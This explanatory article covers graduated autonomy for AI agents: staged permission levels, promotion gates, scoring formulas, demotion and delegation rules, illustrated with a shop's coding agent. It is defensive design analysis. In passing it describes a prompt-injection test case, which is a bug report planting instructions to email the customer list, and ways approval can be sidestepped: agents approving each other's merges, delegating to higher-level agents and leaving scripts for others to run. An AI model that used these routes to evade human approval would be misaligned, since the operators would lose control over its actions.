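# Graduated autonomy for AI agents: staged permissions, promotion gates and limits on unsupervised action

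## What graduated autonomy is and where the idea comes from

In graduated autonomy, an operator gives an AI agent narrow, supervised permissions at first, widens them as evidence of reliable work accumulates, and can take them back. The idea matters most where an agent's mistakes can do real damage, such as breaking the code a business runs on or losing its customers' money. Most published schemes are designs, and few include data on how they worked in practice.

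An agent here means an AI system that uses software tools to act. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define agents as software systems, containing one or more AI models, that operate in an environment and take actions in it. For example, a chatbot can explain a shop's refund policy, but an agent with access to the billing system can issue the refund.

Most teams give an AI agent either full access or read-only access, according to *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a design article from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that gives no figures for the claim. Full access is risky because ordinary access control sets permissions once, at setup, on the assumption that whoever holds them will behave consistently. An agent that has been accurate may start making things up after someone edits its instructions or updates the underlying model. Read-only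 access avoids that risk but makes the agent much less useful, since a person still has to carry out every action.

Auth0, a company that sells login and access software, describes a support agent whose job is to issue small goodwill refunds. The billing system has a single write permission, which covers refunds of any size, changes to payment methods and subscription cancellations. When a user asks for a full refund on a $10,000 order, the agent issues it. The access controls allow the refund, and its log entry looks like one for a legitimate refund. Read-only access would have prevented this, but it would also have blocked the $15 refunds the company wanted the agent to make.

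A more specific permission, such as refunds up to $50, would fix Auth0's case without a series of stages. Graduated autonomy also lets the limit change over time. The limit is $50 this month because the agent has no record yet, and it may rise to $200 later if the agent performs well.

### The parts of a scheme

Take an agent that maintains the code of a small online shop. It updates outdated libraries, repairs failing tests and fixes minor bugs. Programmers usually handle such changes as pull requests. A pull request shows the diff, meaning the lines that the change would add, remove or alter, and it waits until someone merges it into the main code. The shop might set up five levels, with numbers that are purely illustrative:

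| Level | What the agent may do | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Observe | Read the code and test results, and log the fix it would have made | Makes every fix, and compares the log with it |
| 2. Suggest | Write out a proposed diff | Applies it by hand or throws it away |
| 3. Act after approval | Open a pull request, and merge it once a person agrees | Reads and approves each one |
| 4. Merge small changes | Merge without asking if the diff has at most 20 lines, passes the tests and stays out of the payment and login code | Approves everything else, and reads a sample of the small merges afterwards |
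| 5. Merge freely | Merge any change without asking | Looks into alarms and failures |

The agent's **authority** is the set of actions it may take. It grows from reading to proposing to merging over the first three levels. The **autonomy level** is how independently of a person the agent may use that authority, and either can change without the other. For example, the agent may merge a ten-line bug fix at both level 3 and level 4, but the levels differ in whether someone has to agree first. Feng, McDonald and Zhang make much the same distinction by comparing an agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day without supervision with one that has many tools but stops to ask its user for feedback.

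**Approval** is a person's consent to a specific action before it happens. A **cap** is a fixed limit on how much the agent may do, whatever its level. For example, if the shop allows ten merges a day, an agent at level 5 can merge "freely", meaning without asking, but still only ten times a day. The cap is there in case the shop promoted the agent wrongly.

A **promotion gate** is the set of conditions that must hold before the agent moves up one level. To move the agent from level 3 to level 4, the shop might require 200 approved small changes, of which no more than two had to be undone, and the lead engineer's signature. The evidence comes from the supervised record, which logs the results of the agent's work while people were checking it. **Demotion** returns the agent to a lower level. If a library update passes every test but then breaks the checkout page, the agent returns to level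 3 that afternoon.

The signature and the quick demotion come from actual proposals. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) requires evidence of competence and a recorded human authorisation for each promotion, but its system demotes automatically when quality drops. AWS also promotes slowly and demotes at once. The asymmetry makes sense because a mistaken promotion may lose the shop a day's sales, while a mistaken demotion adds some reviewing time.

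It is easy to promote an agent without noticing. If the 20-line limit is raised to 50, the agent is still labeled "level 4", but it can now merge changes that previously needed a person. Under the policy in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), the promotion conditions apply to any change that allows even one consequential request the old limits would have stopped, whatever the level is called.

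An agent also doesn't need to operate at the same level for everything it does. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping a separate record for each class of action because the risks differ. Another restart can often undo a service restart, deleting a branch changes the repository itself, and a proposed text edit has no effect until someone merges it. The shop's agent could operate at level 4 for library updates and at level 2 for anything involving the customer database.

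Existing coding tools can be placed on this ladder. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) reconstructs the history of 29,585 pull requests involving five AI coding tools, 94% of them from April to September 2025. With Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot, agents started at least 96% of the pull requests, yet fewer than 0.1% had a merge that an agent authorised. That looks like level 3, although the logs show only that a person merged the code, not that anyone read it. Most of the sample came from OpenAI's tools, and 76.5% of those pull requests went from first draft to final outcome with no recorded review step.

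Some vendors have since built the boundary between levels 3 and 4 into their products. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026), a survey of the tools' documentation, found that Copilot's agent cannot approve or merge its own pull request, and found no setting to change that. Cursor has a setting, apparently off by default, that lets an agent approve changes below a risk threshold.

### Where the levels come from

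The numbered levels are much older than AI agents. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were studying how people on the surface could operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. A fully autonomous robot was out of reach at the time, and they wanted some of its benefits anyway. Their table of ten levels ran to three pages. The short version that most people cite, which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, reproduce, goes roughly like this:

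1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
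9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

The shop's agent fits this scale well enough. "Suggest" is level 4 and "act after approval" is level 5. Merging small changes is level 7 if the agent reports each merge, and level 8 if it reports merges only when asked.

Sheridan's later textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, explains that the scale was meant to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. It showed designers the options between those extremes. Almost half a century after the scale was published, AWS complained of nearly the same either/or thinking.

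Johnson and colleagues point out that the original title restricted the table to "a single elemental decisive step", but researchers later applied it to whole systems and teams. Merging a pull request is one such step, while maintaining a codebase involves thousands, including choosing which bugs to look at. Johnson and colleagues also doubt that the numbers reliably run from less machine control to more. At level 3 the person chooses, but if the computer has filtered the options and the person has no other way to learn what they were, it is unclear who holds the power. An agent at the "suggest" level has a little of this power too, since a programmer who reads only its suggestions will not learn about the bugs it passed over.

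They also complain that levels give designers no principles to build by. The textbook replies that the 1978 report was never meant to provide any. Both points seem right, so the best-known scale of autonomy doesn't cover when a machine should move from one level to the next.

The other familiar scale is the levels of driving automation for cars, which SAE International, an engineering standards body, issued in January 2014. SAE International's *Automated Driving*, a summary of the standard, sorts the levels by whether the driver or the system steers and controls speed, watches the road, and takes over when something goes wrong, and by how many driving conditions the system can handle. Level 0 has no automation. At Level 1 the system handles steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the system does all the driving in some conditions, but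 the driver must respond to a request to intervene. At Level 4 the system can drive in those conditions even if the driver does not respond, and at Level 5 it can do so in every condition a human driver could manage.

This scale was meant to standardize terms. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) lists its purposes as clarifying the driver's role, helping to settle the scope of laws and standards, giving a framework for technical specifications, and providing a stable shorthand. The 2014 summary calls the levels "descriptive rather than normative" and says they imply "no particular order of market introduction". It also mentions "a step-wise progression through the levels", which may have led some readers to see them as stages to be completed in order. A feature is Level 3 if its maker designed it to do all the driving and to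 call on a human when it needs one; it does not have to pass a test.

The levels in the 2021 edition of SAE International's standard describe the role each party is supposed to play, regardless of what that party actually does. A driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on still counts as the driver. By the same logic, an engineer who clicks "approve" without opening the diff still counts as the approver, and the shop's agent officially remains at level 3.

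Neither scale includes a rule for moving up. Weber and Taneja say that existing taxonomies only describe the levels, and they set out to specify what evidence justifies an increase, who must authorise it and what should trigger a withdrawal. The usual model for graduated autonomy is the workplace. MindStudio, a vendor of agent-building software, compares the agent to a new employee, who does not get the administrator's password and the company credit card on day one. MindStudio also notes that the comparison fails in one respect, because an employee's bad call affects one transaction, while an agent can repeat the same error across thousands before anyone notices.

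### One idea, many names

The idea has no standard name. AWS calls it "graduated autonomy". Weber and Taneja use both that term and "earned autonomy", MindStudio prefers "progressive autonomy", and Vonage's *What's Keeping Your AI Agents in Line?* (2026) uses "autonomy ladder". "Staged autonomy" and the rarer "activation ladder" refer to the same thing. NeuBird's *Earned Autonomy*, labelled "an open standard", is one company's set of principles that it invites others to adopt.

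The level numbers are more misleading than the names because they look precise. In Weber and Taneja's scheme, an agent at L2 works independently and people step in only for exceptions. In *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, an L2 agent hands back finished edits and a person reviews whatever the agent could not verify. At Feng, McDonald and Zhang's Level 2, the user and the agent collaborate, and a Level 2 car needs a driver watching the road. A claim that an agent "operates at Level 2" therefore means almost nothing unless the reader knows which scheme it refers to.

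Every version of graduated autonomy assumes that an agent's conduct under supervision is a guide to its conduct without it. Sometimes that is reasonable, and when it is wrong, a cap on unsupervised action and a quick demotion can limit the damage. But an agent can have an excellent record without being reliable. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a reviewer who approves every one of an agent's database queries, but only after correcting the date range or the target system each time. The approval rate is 100%, yet the agent would make the same error every time if it acted on its own. Weber and Taneja concede a similar weakness in their own gate, since a low rate of corrections may mean that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped looking. In both cases the agent qualifies for promotion under the rules. When does staged promotion make unsupervised action safer, and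 when does it only appear to?

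## What a level of autonomy measures

At level 4, the shop's coding agent may merge small changes without asking anyone. The level doesn't measure how well the agent fixes bugs, what else it can access, or whether the shop could undo a bad merge. Published schemes often combine some of these in one number, so the terms need separate definitions.

**Capability** is what an agent can do when nothing stops it. The shop's agent may be able to rewrite the payment code even though the shop has never let it try. As defined earlier, **authority** is what the agent may do, and **autonomy** is how independently it may do it. An action is **reversible** in a given setting if someone can undo it before the harm spreads. An email to customers can't be taken back. Engineers can undo a bad merge in a minute, but that restores only the code, not the orders that customers abandoned while the checkout page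 was broken.

Definitions of autonomy differ on whether it depends on an agent's design or on how the agent operates in practice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, defines it by how far developers designed the agent to work without its user. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply chains, defines it by how independently the agent carries out decisions in practice. If a person approves an agent's changes without ever opening the diff, the agent is supervised under the first definition but works alone under the second. An operator can set the designed level directly, but the level in practice also depends on how carefully people review what they approve.

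### The role left to the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang grade an agent's autonomy by what its user has to do. To compare levels, they imagine the same agent handling the same request and change only the user's role. The agent can browse the web, run code and write documents, and the request is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

| Level | User's role | How the work gets done |
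|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the work and finds the sources. The agent suggests search terms, summarises on request and completes code. |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and divide up the tasks. The user can edit the plan directly and take over the agent's work at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks which literature to pursue. The user can comment, pause it or request changes, but cannot take over. |
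| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck or needs a sign-off, for example at a login screen. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything. The user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. |

The model, the tools and the request stay the same throughout, so Feng, McDonald and Zhang conclude that autonomy can be a design decision separate from capability. This is clearly right for reducing autonomy, since a developer can make even a very strong agent ask before every step. A developer can also remove the user from a weak agent's work, but then the user won't be there to catch its mistakes. Feng, McDonald and Zhang recommend this only for simple, well-scoped tasks.

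Their top level is also stricter than the shop's. An observer cannot give the agent any input, while the shop's engineers can still step in when an alarm goes off. "Merge freely" would probably be level 4 on this scale.

They propose using the levels in **autonomy certificates**, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of prompts and tools, and environment. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which argues from evidence that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. A third party, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the non-profit METR, would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. If the shop later gave its agent a tool for editing the customer database, the developer would have to renew the certificate, although renewal could be faster for minor changes.

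A certificate of this kind limits an agent's autonomy but does not necessarily limit harm. Feng, McDonald and Zhang compare an agent that can earn money online by itself with one that needs a user's approval first. The risks are similar if the user can approve with one click, even though the agent that needs approval looks safer.

A bigger problem is that "assisted evaluation", the proposed method for assigning levels, largely measures capability. The agent first attempts a set of tasks without help, and if it reaches a set success rate it counts as level 5. If it falls short, a user starts approving and rejecting its actions, then giving it advice, and so on until it passes. The amount of help it needed determines its level. Suppose an agent never asks for help and gets a third of its tasks wrong. It fails the round without help, passes once a user steps in, and receives a lower autonomy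 level than a more accurate agent, even though both would act alone in real use. A certificate based on this test could therefore understate the autonomy of the agents that most need watching.

### What an organisation will answer for

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, grade permission by how much accountability an organisation will accept. They work at ExxonMobil, and they give every system two grades. The capability grade runs from C1, a model that returns a result when someone calls it, to C5, a system that could run an unmanned factory. The "Allowed Autonomy Level" runs from A1 to A5:

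- **A1:** A person starts every task, and the agent does only that task.
- **A2:** The agent recommends, and people take all the actions.
- **A3:** The agent acts under supervision.
- **A4:** People set goals and limits in advance but no longer supervise the steps, some of which may be irreversible.
- **A5:** People set policy, and the agent makes the operating decisions.

Reviewers assess capability first because it sets the maximum autonomy level. A C3 system can go no higher than A3. Reviewers then ask whether the risk is acceptable and, if not, lower the level until it is. If the risk is too high even at A1, the system needs a redesign.

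Two ExxonMobil systems were each assigned a level one below their ceiling. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling sensor data. It can run the repairs alone (C4), but an unsupervised repair job can corrupt other data downstream, so a person approves the consequential ones (A3). The other helps oil and gas engineers, who review about 20,000 free-text field reports a year. It is capable of acting (C3), but it only advises (A2), because there is no independent record to check its answers against, and nobody can undo a sizing error once the equipment is down the well. The examples show how reviewers reason about a level, but not whether the level prevented any harm, and Zheng and colleagues leave results from deployment to future work.

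Zheng and colleagues set a ceiling on a system's autonomy based on its capability, which conflicts with Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scale. A simple program that labels incoming bug reports all night could have very high autonomy on Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scale, since the task is narrow and no user is involved. Under Zheng and colleagues' scheme, its low capability limits it to A1, where a person must start every task. They allow a weaker system more freedom than a stronger one if its scope is tight, but not above its own ceiling. This limit is sensible for a chemical plant but rather strict for a program that can only attach labels.

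A3 also mixes reversibility with autonomy. An action at that level needs human approval, a way to reverse it, or some other mitigation. Zheng and colleagues' example of a reversible action is a coding agent committing changes to a repository. The shop's level 3, where a person approves every merge, and its level 4, where small merges go through without approval, could therefore both be A3. This may not matter to a company deciding whether a system is acceptable, but it matters a lot for a promotion gate, because the promotion the shop most needs to get right, from level 3 to level 4, would happen within A3.

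### Why one number per agent misleads

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage can have its own level. Sheridan also co-wrote the ten-level scale of 1978, and an article hosted by STS Roundtable quotes him as saying in 2000 that he was surprised people had taken those levels so seriously.

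The stages matter even when two agents follow the same approval rule. Suppose an engineer picks a bug, reads the error logs, works out the cause and asks an agent for a fix. In another team, the agent picks the bug, reads the logs, settles on a cause and presents one diff with a short explanation. Both agents are at "act after approval". But the second engineer can check only whether the diff matches the explanation, and would have to redo the earlier stages herself to find out whether the agent chose the right bug or the right cause. After 200 approvals the two agents have identical records, although only the first team's approvals involved much checking of the diagnosis. Parasuraman and colleagues warn that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing it, and here the second engineer's work has changed from programming to checking a summary.

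A single scale also implies that more automation must leave people with less control, which is the main complaint in the STS Roundtable article. But if the shop's agent ran every test and posted a preview of the changed checkout page, the engineer would have both more automation and more control than if the agent posted only a diff.

An operator who keeps separate levels for separate kinds of action can sort them into reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting. The shop might choose these:

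| Action | Example | Permission | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Search the code and error logs | Alone | A wrong search changes nothing, though broad access can expose customer data |
| Write | Change a setting the agent can change back | Alone, within limits | A mistake is recoverable once someone notices it |
| Send | Email a customer about a fixed bug | Draft only | Nobody can unsend a message |
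| Spend | Rent extra servers | After approval | The agent could use up the budget before anyone looks |
| Delete | Remove old customer records | After approval | The loss may be permanent |

An action is a write if the agent can restore the old state itself, without a saved copy, and a deletion if it can't. Having a backup doesn't make a deletion a write, because the backup might be missing or broken when someone needs it. The shop could instead have the agent hide old records and a person delete them a month later. The agent's part would then be reversible, and the shop could reasonably let it do that part alone.

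Some actions belong to more than one class. A script that changes a setting and emails customers about it is both a write and a send, so the stricter permission applies and a person has to send the email. If nobody can predict what a script will do, someone should read it before it runs.

### Three hard cases

The shop copies its code to a test machine with no network connection and lets the agent merge any change without approval all weekend. The agent has the most autonomy possible, with wide authority inside the machine and none outside it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang accept that their level 5 may be justified in such a setting. Zheng and colleagues could call the same arrangement A3, since the shop can reverse everything by wiping the machine. The two labels are compatible because level 5 describes the user's role, while A3 takes account of the consequences.

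The agent is safe here only because the machine is sealed. If someone connects the machine to the network and the copied code includes a working password for the live database, the agent can do real damage with the same permitted authority as before. An autonomy certificate would at least require a new review, because it covers only the environment named in it.

An agent may take 500 steps without further approval after a person approves its plan once. On Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scale, a user who reviews the plan and keeps giving feedback is a consultant, while one who approves it and leaves is close to an observer until something goes wrong. In Zheng and colleagues' terms this is A4, because nobody supervises the steps.

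What the person approved depends on how specific the plan is. If it lists 500 library updates by name and version, the person has approved 500 actions at once. If it reads only "bring the code up to date", the person has granted some authority and left the agent to decide how to use it.

That can still be a reasonable way to delegate. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) points out that institutions already approve rules instead of individual actions, and proposes a "delegation envelope" for agents. The agent acts alone inside the envelope, asks at the boundary, and outside it escalates or does nothing. Often the system can only estimate whether an action *a* is inside, so the proposal allows the action if

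Pr(*a* satisfies the rules) ≥ α(R(*a*)),

where R(*a*) is the severity of the action and α is the required probability, which never falls as severity rises.

A threshold for each step is a weak guarantee for a run of 500 steps. If the threshold is 99% and every step only just meets it, five steps will break the rules on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of a run with no errors is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. With a threshold of 99.9%, it is about 61%. A long run without approvals therefore needs a limit on the whole run as well as a test for each step.

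Feng, McDonald and Zhang define a user as whoever makes the initial request, "human or AI". An agent that needs approval from another agent is therefore at level 4, just as it would be with a human approver. The level fairly describes how the two agents work together, but it is a poor measure of human supervision, because two level 4 agents could approve each other's merges with no person involved.

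If autonomy means independence from a person, an agent and the agent that approves its actions are together acting unsupervised and should be assessed as one system. Zheng and colleagues assess capability this way. Each agent in their sensor-data system is C3, but the system is C4 because the agents together can find a gap, diagnose it and repair it. The approving agent may catch many errors, but how many it catches has to be measured and can't be inferred from an autonomy level.

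### When a supervised agent delegates

The shop's coding agent is at level 3, so a person must approve its merges. It hands a finished change to a deployment agent at level 5, which merges it without asking for approval. Neither agent has broken its own rules, but no person has approved the change.

Baxi (2026), in *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, has a rule against this. Baxi, an independent researcher, proposes sorting agents into tiers by how well they hold up under adversarial tests, with larger budgets and riskier actions at higher tiers. A chain of agents gets the lowest tier of any member:

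f_chain(A₁, …, Aₘ) = min f(R(Aⱼ)),

where R(Aⱼ) is the set of test scores for agent *j* and f converts the scores into a tier. A chain with tiers 4, 2 and 3 may take on only tier 2 tasks. The agent that does the work must also hold the required tier itself, which prevents what Baxi calls "tier laundering", and the agent that delegates is liable for violations.

Baxi's tiers rank tested robustness and permission rather than autonomy, but the same rule works for autonomy levels. A chain with agents at levels 3 and 5 works at level 3, so the deployment agent has to wait for a person to approve this change, even though it normally wouldn't. The rule doesn't depend on Baxi's further claim that robustness is unrelated to model size, for which the evidence is weak. In Baxi's earlier tests with invented claims, the correlation was 0.08 across nine models, but with so few models the true figure could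 plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

Taking the lowest level among the agents doesn't limit authority, though. O'Reilly's *Who Authorized That?* describes an agent that has permission to read first-quarter revenue figures and passes them to a charting agent, which sends them to an outside service to draw the chart. Every agent stays within what it understands to be its scope, but the figures still leave the company. The agents could all be at the same autonomy level, and then taking the lowest would change nothing.

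Fixing this requires a rule about permissions. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), each agent in a chain gets only the permissions that its own role and the previous agent's scope have in common:

S(pᵢ) = S(pᵢ₋₁) ⊓ S_role(pᵢ).

Suppose a support agent may issue refunds up to $50 and a payments agent may issue refunds up to $10,000. When the payments agent acts for the support agent, its limit is $50. Likewise, the charting agent could send the revenue figures outside only if the agent that gave it the figures could also do so. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) adds an optional limit on the number of handovers.

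Existing login standards don't enforce this. *Agent Delegation Chain* (Asor, 2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, explains that OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an existing standard for delegated access, can record everyone in the chain. But the system receiving a request considers only the current agent and the main permissions, and treats the rest as history. Asor would require each step's permissions to be a subset of the previous step's, and would require the system that finally carries out the action to check this.

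Under the subset rule, an agent that only assigns work to others must itself hold every permission those agents need, or the work stops. The shop would have to let its coordinating agent issue refunds, merge code and email customers, even if its only job is to sort requests. Those permissions would make it a much more attractive target for an attacker. The shop could keep the coordinator's autonomy low, but a person would then have to approve much of what passes through it.

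All of these rules also rely on someone recording the delegation. Baxi offers a proof that a group of agents cannot combine their strengths to exceed the level of its weakest member, but the proof assumes that every route through the group counts as a delegation chain. If the coding agent leaves a script in a shared folder and the deployment agent runs whatever it finds there, the system may have no recorded chain to apply the lowest level to.

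## Rules for moving an agent up and down

The owner of the shop wants to know whether the coding agent, now at level 3, can start merging small changes without asking. Most published schemes name the levels but leave the decision to promote an agent to judgment. Two give rules precise enough to apply with numbers. AWS calculates a score and promotes the agent when the score stays high enough. Weber and Taneja count how often people correct the agent and also require a person's authorisation. Neither reports a test of its promotion rules.

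### The AWS score

In AWS's design, every new agent starts in the lowest of four tiers, however well it did in tests. Software scores its last 50 actions on five measures, each from 0 to 100, and takes a weighted average:

total = 0.25 × accuracy + 0.20 × safety + 0.20 × consistency + 0.20 × compliance + 0.15 × efficiency.

Accuracy is how often the agent completes its tasks correctly. Safety covers whether it stays within its boundaries, uses only permitted tools and detects hostile content. Consistency is how closely its tool use matches its past pattern. Compliance covers its reasoning before it acts and whether it follows guardrails. Efficiency falls when it retries needlessly or wastes resources.

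| Tier | Score range | What the agent may do | Promotion into the tier | Demotion out of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 Probation | 0–40 | Read and list, with two tools visible | Starts here | None |
| T2 Supervised | 41–70 | Also write, with a person approving high-risk actions | 46 | 41 |
| T3 Trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review | 76 | 71 |
| T4 Autonomous | 91–100 | Anything, with an audit afterwards | 96 | 91 |

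For a promotion, an agent's score has to stay above the threshold for a window of 50 actions. Each score covers the latest 50 actions, so the rule most naturally means that a promotion depends on 99 actions. The system scores every tool call, so the shop's agent might reach 99 actions while fixing only two or three bugs.

The gap between the last two columns is an example of **hysteresis**, meaning an agent needs a higher score to enter a tier than to stay in it. If an agent's score drifted between 69 and 73, a single threshold at 71 could make it gain and lose the right to execute changes several times a day. Under AWS's rule, it drops to T2 once and stays there until it can hold a score of 76. The gap is fairly wide. If accuracy is the share of actions that succeed, five points of the total score correspond to ten extra failures in 50 actions.

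Hysteresis also means that the score alone doesn't determine the tier. An agent with a score of 73 may be in T2 or T3, depending on which tier it was in before, so the system has to store each agent's history. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* sensibly requires that this history not come from the agent itself.

A single score is a weak basis for promotion because it may not measure how well an agent writes. An agent in T1 can only read and list, so it is promoted to T2, where it can write, based only on those actions. This is tolerable because a person approves the high-risk writes in T2. But many of the agent's actions in T2 may still be reads, and its next promotion removes most of those approvals.

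The score also combines easy and hard work. Suppose 45 of the last 50 actions were library updates, all correct, and the other five were changes to the payment code, all wrong. Accuracy is then 90. If the other four measures are perfect, the total is 97.5, which is enough for promotion to full access, including the payment code.

### Why safety has its own floor

AWS counts safety as a fifth of the total but also sets a separate minimum for it, and an agent that falls below the minimum moves down at once, whatever its total. To see why, take an agent with a safety score of 60 and scores of 98 on everything else:

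0.80 × 98 + 0.20 × 60 = 78.4 + 12 = 90.4.

The agent has a serious safety problem, yet its total is only 0.6 points below the top tier's range. If the 98s were 99s, the total would be 91.2, inside that range. Averaging lets the agent's speed, accuracy and consistency hide its repeated attempts to do things it shouldn't.

The share of proposed actions that operators reject also limits the safety score, so if they reject 30%, safety can be at most 70. But safety makes up only 20% of the total, so an agent with perfect scores on the other four measures could still total 80 + 0.20 × 70 = 94. That total is high enough for an agent already in T4 to stay there, even though operators reject 30% of what it proposes.

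Other cases follow from the same sum:

- To enter T4, an agent with four perfect scores needs a safety score above 80, so operators must reject fewer than 20% of its proposals.
- To stay in T4, it needs a safety score above 55, so operators can reject nearly 45%.
- To enter T3, it needs no safety score at all, because the other four measures already give it 80 points and the threshold is 76.

The calculation shows that the total can't be relied on to stop an unsafe agent, so the separate floor has to do it. Four perfect scores are still unlikely when operators are rejecting so much, since the same mistakes would usually lower accuracy or compliance too. AWS suggests that readers start with its published weights and tier boundaries, but it gives no value for the floor, so they have to choose the most important number themselves. A 30% rejection rate would trigger a demotion with a floor of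 75 but not with a floor of 65.

Rejections also become rarer as the agent moves up. In T2, a person approves or rejects high-risk actions. In T4, people only audit what the agent has already done, so there may be few proposals to reject. The limit on the safety score would then rise just because there were fewer rejections.

Whenever someone changes the agent's prompt, configuration or tool definitions, the new version runs on a staging system against cases with known answers. Some of these are adversarial, such as **prompt injection**, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read. For the shop, a test case might be a bug report that tells the agent to email the customer list to a stranger. A single unauthorised tool call in any adversarial case blocks the release, however well the agent does on the other cases. This strictness makes sense because an attacker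 who finds one request that works can send it again. A pass is still stronger evidence with 500 adversarial cases than with five, and AWS doesn't say how many to use.

### Correction rates and a signature

Weber and Taneja keep a separate record for each skill, so the shop's library updates could not hide its payment errors. An agent first only observes. At L0 it writes drafts and a supervisor reviews all of them, at L1 a person approves its outputs before they have any outside effect, and at L2 it works independently. The move from observing to L0 needs only a person's authorisation after a set number of sessions. Later promotions also need evidence, which comes mainly from the correction rate:

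ρ(W) = (1/|W|) Σ c(x), summed over every output x in W.

W is a window of consecutive outputs, and c(x) is 1 if a person had to correct output x and 0 otherwise. If people correct 3 of 20 outputs, ρ is 15%. The windows used for promotion don't overlap. To move up a tier at window *t*, the agent must meet these conditions:

- **C1, improvement:** ρ(Wₜ) < ρ(Wₜ₋ₖ), with *k* = 3. The correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
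- **C2, few corrections left:** ρ(Wₜ) ≤ τ_corr. The rate is also no higher than a fixed limit.
- **Q1, quality:** at least a share *p* of the outputs in the window score τ or more. This applies only where the operator has a validated way to score quality.
- **Authorisation:** H_auth = 1, meaning that a person has explicitly approved the promotion and the system has recorded it.

The operator has to choose the window size, τ_corr, τ and *p*. Suppose the shop uses windows of 20 outputs and sets τ_corr at 10%, with no quality scorer. An agent that starts badly and improves might produce this record:

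| Window | Corrections | Rate | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 30% | No earlier window | No |
| 2 | 4 | 20% | No earlier window | No |
| 3 | 3 | 15% | No earlier window | No |
| 4 | 1 | 5% | Yes (5% < 30%) | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | 0% | Yes (0% < 20%) | Yes |
| 6 | 0 | 0% | Yes (0% < 15%) | Yes |
| 7 | 0 | 0% | Yes (0% < 5%) | Yes |
| 8 | 0 | 0% | No (0% = 0%) | Yes |

The lead engineer could authorise a promotion after window 4. If she waits for more evidence and the agent makes no mistakes in the next 80 outputs, by window 8 the rule no longer lets her promote it. C1 requires the correction rate to be lower than it was three windows earlier, so it blocks any agent whose rate was already zero then. An agent that makes no mistakes from the start can therefore never pass.

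C1 is also a poor filter for agents that are good and steady, because they will pass eventually but chance determines when. If an agent's true correction rate stays at 5% and each window holds 20 outputs, the current window has fewer corrections than the earlier one about 34% of the time.

Weber and Taneja want C1 to detect real improvement without reacting to normal variation, which suits an apprentice that makes many mistakes at first. But the shop needs to know whether the agent is good enough, and improvement is only indirect evidence of that. Changing "<" to "≤" would let the faultless agent through. Requiring C2 to hold for several windows in a row would be better still, because it would measure whether the agent is good enough.

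Weber and Taneja's pilot doesn't settle any of this, because it tested the quality of an agent's outputs, and no agent in it earned or lost a tier. A Qwen model answered 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, and a Gemma model scored the answers on six measures, including whether they were grounded in the approved sources and whether they gave a realistic next step. The average score rose from 0.717 with plain document retrieval to 0.957 after the system had captured an expert's methods. It fell to 0.930 when the topics shifted, and a different way of combining answers brought it back to 0.957. The Gemma model scored the answers before any person had checked them, and Weber and Taneja report no confidence intervals.

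The two rule sets differ most clearly in the authorisation they require. AWS's transition rules work from scores and include no human sign-off. A person signing off can consider things that aren't in the record, such as a sale next week during which a broken checkout page would cost ten times as much as usual. Sign-off also identifies who has to explain the decision later. It adds little if the person approves whatever the software recommends.

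### What a gate can require

The conditions in these and other schemes fall into six groups. The examples in this table are for the shop's move from level 3 to level 4.

| Condition | Example | What it establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of cases | 200 approved small changes | There is a record to judge | All 200 may have been easy |
| Success rate | At most two of them undone | How often the supervised work went wrong | A typo counts the same as a lost order |
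| Adversarial test | No forbidden action when a bug report contains planted instructions | The agent resists the attacks in the test | Attacks nobody thought of |
| Named person's authorisation | The lead engineer signs | Someone is accountable | She may not have read the record |
| Working rollback | Engineers undo a trial merge within five minutes | A bad merge won't last long | Orders lost in those five minutes |
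| Safety case | A written argument for letting this agent merge these changes | Why the evidence supports this permission | A hazard the argument leaves out |

Counts and success rates are the most common promotion criteria because they are easy to automate. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, recommends at least three work cycles before the first promotion, five before the second and eight before the third. The error rate must be below the tier's threshold, with no critical errors during the period. The rising numbers are reasonable because each promotion removes some of the checking that would catch a mistaken earlier promotion. *HAIF* also requires someone to confirm that the checking required at the new tier is feasible and that the team has the resources for it. For example, a team that plans to check a tenth of its small merges needs an engineer with time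 to do so.

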